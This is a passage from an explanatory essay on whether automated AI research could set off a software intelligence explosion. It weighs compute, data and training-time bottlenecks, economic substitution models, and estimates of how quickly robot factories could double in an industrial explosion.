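So the case makes a software explosion a serious possibility, but does not show that it will happen. Eth and Davidson put the chance at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays fixed and people do not step in to prevent it. A later survey of the arguments, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), similarly concludes that there is a coherent path to a software explosion that fits the existing evidence, and that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the necessary threshold.

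### How far the loop could run

Eth and Davidson think AI software would still be far from the best possible when an accelerating loop began. If it were already close, the loop would achieve little. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, to become a productive adult, so learning to do a skilled job takes about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs were using nearly 10^26 when they wrote, and the first systems to automate AI research will probably use much more. Just matching human learning would therefore make training at least a hundred times more efficient, and they see no reason why people should be the best learners possible.

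The comparison favors the software view in one way, because it includes only what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution had already shaped the person's brain, whereas an AI model starts from random numbers. The comparison still suggests that software has a good deal of room to improve.

The limit also affects whether the loop starts, since *r* must fall toward zero as software nears its best possible form. If AI can take over the research earlier, more easy improvements will be left for it to find, so Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon.

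A simulation by Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) includes both the feedback and a limit of this kind. 80,000 Hours calls Davidson's model the most complete it has seen, and reports his estimate that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. Three years of that growth in a single year would turn, for example, ten million digital workers into about 270 million, and each of them would also be more capable.

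A simple calculation shows how much such estimates depend on the ceiling. Eth and Davidson very roughly equate a year of recent progress, counting both software and chips, with six doublings of AI capacity. Three years of progress is then 18 doublings. If the first takes one month and *r* stays at 1.2, all 18 take about eight months. Ten years of progress is 60 doublings, and with no ceiling the extra 42 take only another five weeks. Whether progress stops after the equivalent of three years, ten years or some other amount depends on how much room for improvement is left, which is even less certain than *r*.

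Progress could also be fast for a while with *r* below one. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Without any new chips, AI capacity would grow about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which is not far from the recent pace. Growth would then slow considerably. Eth and Davidson add that anyone planning to pause AI development by freezing the chip supply should allow for this extra year of progress, because it would come when AI could already do the research.

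### Whether training time stops the acceleration

Three-month training runs would limit AI systems to building a few generations of successors a year. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that developers can shorten the runs. When a better method halves the compute needed for training, a company can build a stronger model in the same time, or an equally strong one in half the time. Companies now mostly want the stronger model, but they would have more reason to finish early if a model were likely to be out of date within weeks.

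Shortening training runs as research speeds up can delay the acceleration only slightly. On Davidson's central estimate, software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time, and they can use a sixth doubling for that. The acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. If research instead doubled its speed with every doubling of software, halving the training time would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two, so training time slows the most extreme scenarios much more than the moderate ones.

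This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modeled a sudden start, in which software is already doubling every month but the latest training run took 100 days. In one version of that model, capabilities became infinite after 5 months if improvements took effect immediately, and after 16 months if they required retraining. With an initial run of 30 days, retraining lengthened the process from 5 months to 10. He concluded that a software explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still took about three months when it began. It could finish sooner if improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools or prompts, were large.

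Davidson's reply assumes that a training run needing half the compute also finishes in half the time. This cannot hold forever, because some training steps must happen in sequence. Eth and Davidson also point out that software gains used to shorten training runs can't be used to improve the AI researchers. If software progress needs all of its gains to keep accelerating, there may be none left for shortening runs. I think the reply shows that today's three-month training time is not a fixed obstacle, but it does not show how short a useful run can become.

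Davidson answers the objection about training data in much the same way. He argues in the 2026 article that some data shortages would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would but is still quicker than the one before, progress arrives later and continues to accelerate.

### Tasks that resist automation

The argument so far assumes that AI can do all of the research. If it can do only 95 percent, the human researchers can move to the remaining 5 percent, which Eth and Davidson note would receive 20 times as much human effort as before. Research could go up to 20 times faster if people can retrain for the remaining tasks and the tasks can be divided among that many people.

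The limit of 20, like the fivefold limit when AI does 80 percent of the labor, holds only while AI's share stays the same. If people are needed for only 2.5 percent of the work a year later, the limit rises to 40, and at 1.25 percent it rises to 80. Hard tasks therefore need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes, though on indirect evidence. A single essential task that AI never learned would eventually stop the acceleration, but there could still be a very large speedup first.

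However, automating more research tasks is not enough by itself to drive rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly without adding AI workers, which would require greater efficiency.

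Davidson now places the start of the process before full automation, at roughly the milestone Cotra calls parity, when AI alone would make about as much progress as people alone. He guesses that people and AI together might then achieve ten times as much as people alone, because they are good at different things.

People most often expect AI to struggle with research taste. In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark argue that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. There have been a few, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but they arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at this kind of work, so they think gains can compound even if it never develops good taste, with each person setting the direction for far more work than before. They also suspect that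 AI will acquire taste as it has acquired other skills it once lacked, and they cite early signs of improvement from Anthropic's own research sessions.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes the work similarly in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, where 800 look for small and medium-sized efficiency gains and 200 explore new approaches. Together, such gains might make training four times as efficient each year. Models rarely come up with great insights, but Ball asks whether they need to if a brilliant researcher can have many automated juniors test every variation on an idea.

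He estimates that automated researchers might raise the yearly gain from fourfold to fortyfold if there are many improvements that nobody has had time to look for, though he thinks that unlikely. If people were already finding most of what was worth finding, the gain might only rise to eightfold, or to 4.8-fold. Even a fortyfold gain would amount to about 2.7 years of software progress at the current rate in one year, because a fourfold gain is two doublings and a fortyfold gain is a little over five.

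Incremental work is therefore a good reason to expect a large speedup, but a weaker reason to expect one that keeps growing. If people still have to spend a fixed share of the effort on choosing directions, that share limits the speedup, as in the 95 percent example. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI leaves a smaller share to people or helps them choose better.

The supply of chips could also still limit progress. Trying ideas and fixing what breaks requires running experiments, and Favaro and Clark themselves attribute large-scale progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon the results come back. They expect that once AI does all of the research, the pace will depend on how much compute is available and how fast AI finds further efficiencies. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of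 AI progress*, much of the measured improvement so far may have come from better data and a handful of innovations that help mainly in larger training runs, rather than from many small discoveries. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to repeat that kind of progress.

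## The view that computing power and data hold the software loop back

Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research a great deal but do not expect the speedup to reinforce itself. They point out that research requires chips to test new ideas and data to train new models, as well as thinking. A company that gained a million automated researchers overnight would still have the same chips and data.

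How much limited computing power holds the loop back depends on whether researchers and chips are complements or substitutes. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a firm with a hundred times as many drivers and no more cars would carry few extra passengers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain how researchers and chips could be either. Researchers can partly replace chips if they design experiments more carefully, choose better ones, or settle the details on small models first. But if every promising idea eventually needs an expensive test, extra researchers will mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

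### A hundred times the labor on the same chips

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative prices change. Suppose researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about 5 percent more compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 2, it will use about 21 percent more. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

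Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research labor by 100 while its experimental compute stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weight, so at the start one percent more of either yields half a percent more research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula averages the reciprocals of the two inputs and inverts the result. The average of 1 and 1/100 is 0.505, so research effort rises only 1.98 times. At an elasticity of 2, the formula averages the square roots and squares the result. The average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, so effort rises about 30 times.

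| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When the elasticity is below one, research effort has a ceiling that extra intelligence cannot raise. Whitfill and Wu show that runaway software progress would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. In that case, a human staff of constant size could have started runaway progress without AI, which they find fairly implausible. When the elasticity is above one, there is no ceiling, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their estimates of the elasticity are above or below one depending on how they count compute.

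At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, research could still become up to 16 times faster before the supply of chips limited it. That would be an enormous change, even though the speedup would not sustain itself. The ceiling also depends on the weights given to people and chips. Equal weights assume that the two are about equally scarce today. If chips had a weight of only 20 percent, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be a fivefold speedup instead of a twofold one.

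Forethought replies that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. But this may not help if researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the newest model, a possibility Whitfill and Wu consider. A laboratory whose research chips could run ten such experiments before the improvement could still run only ten afterward, because the new method would make the newest model more capable without reducing the compute used to train it.

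Small experiments could loosen the limit that computing power sets. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. But human researchers can already do this, so a fixed thousandfold saving does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, or at picking the experiments worth running.

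### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies act as if experiments matter. Only about 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to final training runs.

That figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI started with numbers that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion, or 3 to 24 percent of the $5 billion total. Even at the top of that range, most of the $5 billion went to things other than GPT-4.5's final run.

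The spending totals for the two Chinese companies in the 2026 follow-up are more certain, because both companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final training runs took a larger share at MiniMax than at Z.ai or OpenAI, but this depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what the leaders have learned. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

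These shares show that experiments are valuable at current prices. They do not establish the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, since a laboratory might also spend heavily on experiments if chips were a cheap replacement for scarce researchers. OpenAI leans toward seeing the two as complements. In its 2026 account of research inside the company, it calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

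### Better methods that need bigger runs

Chips may also limit how much a good idea helps once someone has found it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer and changed one feature at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the weights or the way the network keeps track of word order. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. For most features, the difference was less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the gains overlapped, and together the changes gave only a 7.9-fold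 improvement. Adding published estimates for untested features brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They then tested whether the gains grow with scale by training models of increasing size in three families: the modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without several of the refinements made since 2017, and the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the refinements saved about the same fraction of compute at every size. The LSTMs fell further behind as scale grew, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

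At the training budgets typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which also helps more in larger runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain was a factor of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale accounted for 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

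If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is a few old inventions becoming more useful as training runs grow. Suppose a company trained the same modern design every year, using more chips each time. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs trained with equal compute, because the gap widens as the runs get larger. It would not rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, and the apparent progress would stop if the company stopped adding chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for a small run of fixed size, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, which is less than chips did.

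A shortage of chips could also keep researchers from recognizing good ideas, since a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small one. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Both problems weaken the reply that small experiments can substitute for large ones.

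The weakest part of the study is its extrapolation from LSTM tests that all used fewer than 10^17 operations to training runs as large as 10^23. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on the original 22,000-fold estimate, notes this gap and got the impression from speaking with Gundlach that the team lacked the chips for bigger tests. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling rates by 25 percent in either direction. But the study stops in 2023, before training for step-by-step reasoning became common, and it includes no experiments on data.

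Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that most past gains in pre-training probably depended on growing compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of that slower progress came from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

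However, the essay argues that the same finding could make a software explosion more likely. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what researchers could find at large scale. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations might use methods that were worthless at 10^27. Good ideas would also be easier to spot at larger scale, just as even a clumsy Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. This supports the software view only if a large buildout of chips comes first, so it mainly bears on when the loop could start.

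Ho sees other ways around the limit. Automated researchers might discover a method that scales much better than today's, or a great many small improvements that work at any size. He suspects both are hard, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. He now considers a software explosion less likely than he used to, but still possible. He puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold within a year at about 15 percent.

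### How much of the progress came from data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, explains the missing efficiency differently. His *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with all the progress that extra compute cannot explain, although much of it comes from better training data. The main example compares two openly released models, Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen3 (2025). They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that closely match what developers test.

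Such data can be expensive. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. Developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show their reasoning, and they build replicas of websites and computer systems where agents can practice. Millidge took the need for this human-made material as a sign that current models lack some core ability to learn, and he moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later. If he is right, a million automated researchers could run short of training data as well as chips.

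He admits that his evidence is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing his view by training old and new architectures on both old and new data with the same compute. The published comparisons that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed give him only partial support. One newer collection of web text was about ten times as efficient as older ones, but most of the older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Those comparisons leave out the expert-written and artificial data that he considers most important. The value of careful selection may also shrink as models grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

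The arguments about data and scale partly compete, since they explain the same past gains. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. If better data caused most of the gains, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle, and AI might be able to make the data itself. Ho raises the possibility that better practice environments alone could drive a software explosion, but does not know how far that could go.

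Artificial data have helped most where a stronger model already exists to produce them. DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Imitation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of ability, but it cannot by itself take a model beyond its teacher. In mathematics and programming, AI can go further by generating many attempts and learning from those that pass an automatic check. A lack of data is more likely to hold progress back where judging an answer takes an expert or a long wait.

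### The apples within reach

Researchers could also run short of improvements that AI is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People work more slowly and can reach the whole tree. With λ as the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x* as spending and *r* as the speed of picking per dollar, and with subscripts for human (H) and agent (A), the share left on the tree is

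λ*e*^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>).

The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach half the apples and pick five times as fast per dollar. If a given budget lets people alone pick 39 percent of the apples, the same budget lets agents alone pick 46 percent. With twice the budget, people pick 63 percent and agents pick just under 50 percent, which they cannot exceed however much is spent.

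In this model, each new generation of AI gives a one-time jump. The company runs its agents until they stop finding much, then goes back to relying on people, who make progress at the same rate as before. Running the agents again does not produce a second jump. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stopped making progress.

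People who hold this view cite a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI helped with four recent records. Two of those, which swapped in faster library code and merged two operations, each saved about one percent. Muon, a new optimizer devised by people, had saved 21 percent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience when he let an AI agent work on his own small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 percent faster. He had missed all of them himself, but he didn't yet consider them groundbreaking research.

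*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows a single agent for longer. The agent's first six ideas brought most of the improvement, the next seven added small gains, and few of the 29 after that helped. It kept proposing plausible variations without detecting that it had exhausted this type of change. Progress resumed only after a person allowed it to make other kinds of change.

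Most of these examples date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer models can find harder improvements. The software loop depends on how many more improvements agents can find each time their abilities increase. Cunningham and Shetty measure ability by the length of task an agent can complete, in terms of how long the task would take a person. If doubling that length lets agents find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation, progress sustains itself without human help for as long as enough improvements remain just beyond the agents' current abilities.

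AI's contribution may differ between parts of AI development. Most improvements to prompts and to the software around a model are probably within agents' reach, because agents can test them cheaply. Pre-training improvements are probably harder for them to find, since it takes an expensive run to learn whether a change works at scale. People can also create more work that agents can do, because each deep discovery leaves many small adjustments to find. The theoretical model leaves out the cost of experiments and the help that AI gives to human researchers, so it probably understates both the limits on AI's contribution and the contribution itself.

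### Losses that grow with the number of agents

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits. He argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress from taking off. He expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. He says agents do well when they have one number to improve, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without letting one improvement spoil another. He thinks more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

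Lambert also expects each additional agent to contribute less. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. He also expects company leaders to argue about who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips before handing them over, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

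If friction wasted the same share of the work in every generation, it would only delay acceleration, like the data shortages Davidson describes. Lambert's argument depends on that share growing as companies add agents, and he says that more agents bring more loss and repetition. Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, because copies can share what they learn. The evidence so far is much better for a few agents on narrow problems than for thousands of agents working together, which is the case that matters most here.

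The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in November does not settle the matter either. Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as companies used AI to refine every part of their work. "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", he wrote, referring to an S-shaped curve in which growth speeds up and then levels off. He thinks engineering and routine optimization will be largely automated, but this will not produce the new approaches AI needs next, such as models that keep learning after release.

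## The view that chips, factories and robots complete the loop

A fixed stock of chips limits the gains from better software, but AI could also help make more chips. If AI systems could run factories, build power plants and operate robots, physical production would become part of the feedback loop. People who hold this view think production could then keep accelerating, even if better software alone would speed up progress only temporarily.

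### From self-copying machines to robot factories

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine uses a tape of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't need to include plans of itself, which would have to include plans of those plans, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA much as this machine uses its tape.

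A NASA summer study applied the idea to industry in 1980. Its members sketched a design, which NASA never built, for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build another factory like itself in about a year. At that rate, one factory would become about a thousand in ten years.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out that factories can already double a stock of machines in weeks or months. But machines are of little use without workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would rise in proportion to the stock of machines, and Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or so. He is wary of most claims that a feedback loop will speed up growth, because people can imagine millions of loops and he counts only about five that ever caused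 a large jump. He makes an exception for this one because the missing part, a substitute for workers, is already known.

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that the world's car industry handles enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year. This is about right, since roughly 90 million vehicles at 1.5 tons each would provide 135 kilograms per robot. In his account, AI systems use headsets to direct the people who convert the car plants and assemble the first robots. He thought that in less than a year the robots could be doing more physical work than all of humanity, and that their numbers could then double within months.

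### How two weak loops can accelerate together

A feedback loop that would fade on its own can accelerate when joined to another. Suppose a one percent improvement in software raises the rate of discovery in software by 0.6 percent, and a one percent improvement in hardware raises it by another 0.5 percent. Hardware research responds in the same way, speeding up by 0.6 percent when hardware improves by one percent and by another 0.5 percent when software does.

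If only software improves, the feedback strength is 0.6, and each tenfold gain cuts the growth rate by about 60 percent. If only hardware improves, the strength is 0.5, and growth also slows. But if both improve by one percent, the rate of discovery in each field rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent. The combined strength is 1.1, so each tenfold gain in both raises the growth rate by about 26 percent.

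Chips and software each have to speed up research on the other. If better chips speed up software research but better software doesn't speed up chip research, chip progress fades because its strength is only 0.6, and software progress eventually fades too. If the two links are unequal, the combined strength in this example is 0.6 plus the square root of their product. Links of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.99, which is just too weak to keep progress from fading.

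*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors that make one another more productive. The paper's model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

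The model does not require AI to automate every sector fully. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity, or infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change the result as long as automation advanced fast enough. The six-year figure is not a forecast. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it mainly supports the claim that a little automation in other sectors can push a fairly strong software loop past the threshold. It is weaker evidence about cases where the software loop is weak.

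In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give very rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in each loop. The odds don't account for regulation or other human obstacles.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when joined to the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
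| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

Each doubling of cumulative research effort on chip technology has recently halved the cost of computing roughly five times, and the estimate starts from this return of five. Human thinking is perhaps 60 percent of that effort, which lowers the return to about three. Better chips also allow more capable models to be trained, which might raise it to six. The three researchers then lower it to four because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because many experts think current chip technology is near its limits. They still think the return is well above one.

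The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the loop starts at the threshold for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in robot technology that comes from having more robots makes growth faster than exponential. Software research doesn't start at that threshold, because repeating an old discovery achieves nothing, whereas a second identical factory is as useful as the first. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

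The loops also share some weaknesses. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if more compute did not produce much more intelligence. If the loops' odds were independent, the chance that at least one of the three accelerates on its own would be about 96 percent, and joining the loops should only help. The 90 percent in the table is lower because the loops could all fail for the same reason.

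### Better use of human hands

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how physical growth might unfold. They expect three overlapping stages: human labor directed by AI, factories run entirely by robots, and nanotechnology.

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers wear phones or headsets with cameras, and AI systems watch and advise them as they work. The systems also use the recordings to reorganize whole factories, and coordinate large projects by adjusting plans as work proceeds.

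Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Studies of workers within the same firm find that the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organization might triple output again. Output could double again as people move into manual work after AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, which they round to 10.

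The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers. Extra workers also need tools, materials and space. Shulman, who suggested a similar gain of five to ten times, acknowledged that his estimate leaves out the delay in building new equipment for them. But even a threefold gain would be very large by historical standards and would help build the first wave of robots. The gain would happen only once, because both the number of workers and their efficiency are limited.

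### The first robot doubling time

Growth can continue past that limit once robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The robot doubling time is how long such a network takes to make as many machines as it already has. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but people did most of the work.

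Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One method compares the value of factory capital with the value it produces each year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper prints both figures in billions, which must be an error, since all private equipment and structures in the country are worth about $27 trillion.) If all the output were new factory capital, it would equal the existing stock in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

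Davidson and Hadshar then correct this figure:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build. They consider the effect small, because companies in a great hurry can build very ambitious factories in less than a year.
- Human labor is roughly half the cost of producing capital, and the simple ratio leaves it out. They expect this to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night.
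- AI could manage production much better than people do, which might make the doubling time two to four times shorter.

The last correction alone would cut the 2.1 years to between six months and a year, and they settle on about a year or less. Their estimate therefore depends on assuming that AI management at least doubles productivity.

The other method is to calculate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that skilled AI direction makes it twice as productive per hour. It would therefore do about $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

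That is too short for a doubling time, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but the stock of robots doubles every year, they have to recover that cost in one year, which makes the factory's share of the price ten times larger. With a two-year doubling time, the share is only five times larger. A robot does $480,000 of work in two years, which would roughly cover this higher price even if the whole original price were factory costs. Building factories very quickly would also raise costs. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human mental work, perhaps half the current cost of making a robot, brings it back to about one year.

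Shulman made the same correction for factory costs in 2023, and he distinguished payback in dollars from physical copying. The $240,000 is what people charge for the work today. That price will fall once robots are plentiful, but a robot will still need the same steel, motors and factory space. Davidson and Hadshar also trust this method less than the other. They put the first doubling time at about a year in their main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix with the calculations. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

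### A calculation for the whole economy

Manufacturing also depends on mines, power plants and construction firms, which need capital of their own. Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving includes them in his calculations in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. Von Neumann devised a method for calculating from such data the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make.

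Binder published the details in an earlier series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost to those in the rows above.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
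| More expensive minerals and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of the output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what must be built. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4 percent of output, while construction and machinery together are about 37 percent, up from 6 percent today. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, assuming plants run as they do now.

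The calculation holds technology fixed apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. This separates physical growth from research, where each new idea may be harder to find than the last. A later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes producers can choose methods that suit rapid growth, such as using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

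Binder's result agrees well with Forethought's one-year estimate, but the two are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its method of comparing factory capital with yearly output, and both estimates rely on the same government statistics. Binder's is stronger because it covers the whole supply chain and includes construction delays. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the work.

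The fast rates also apply only after the economy has shifted toward making machines. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few autonomous robots, and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

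### From yearly doublings to weekly ones

If robots never improved, their number would grow at a steady exponential rate. Growth accelerates if producers learn to use less work and material per robot as they make more of them. Halving both lets the same stock of machines produce robots twice as fast, which halves the doubling time.

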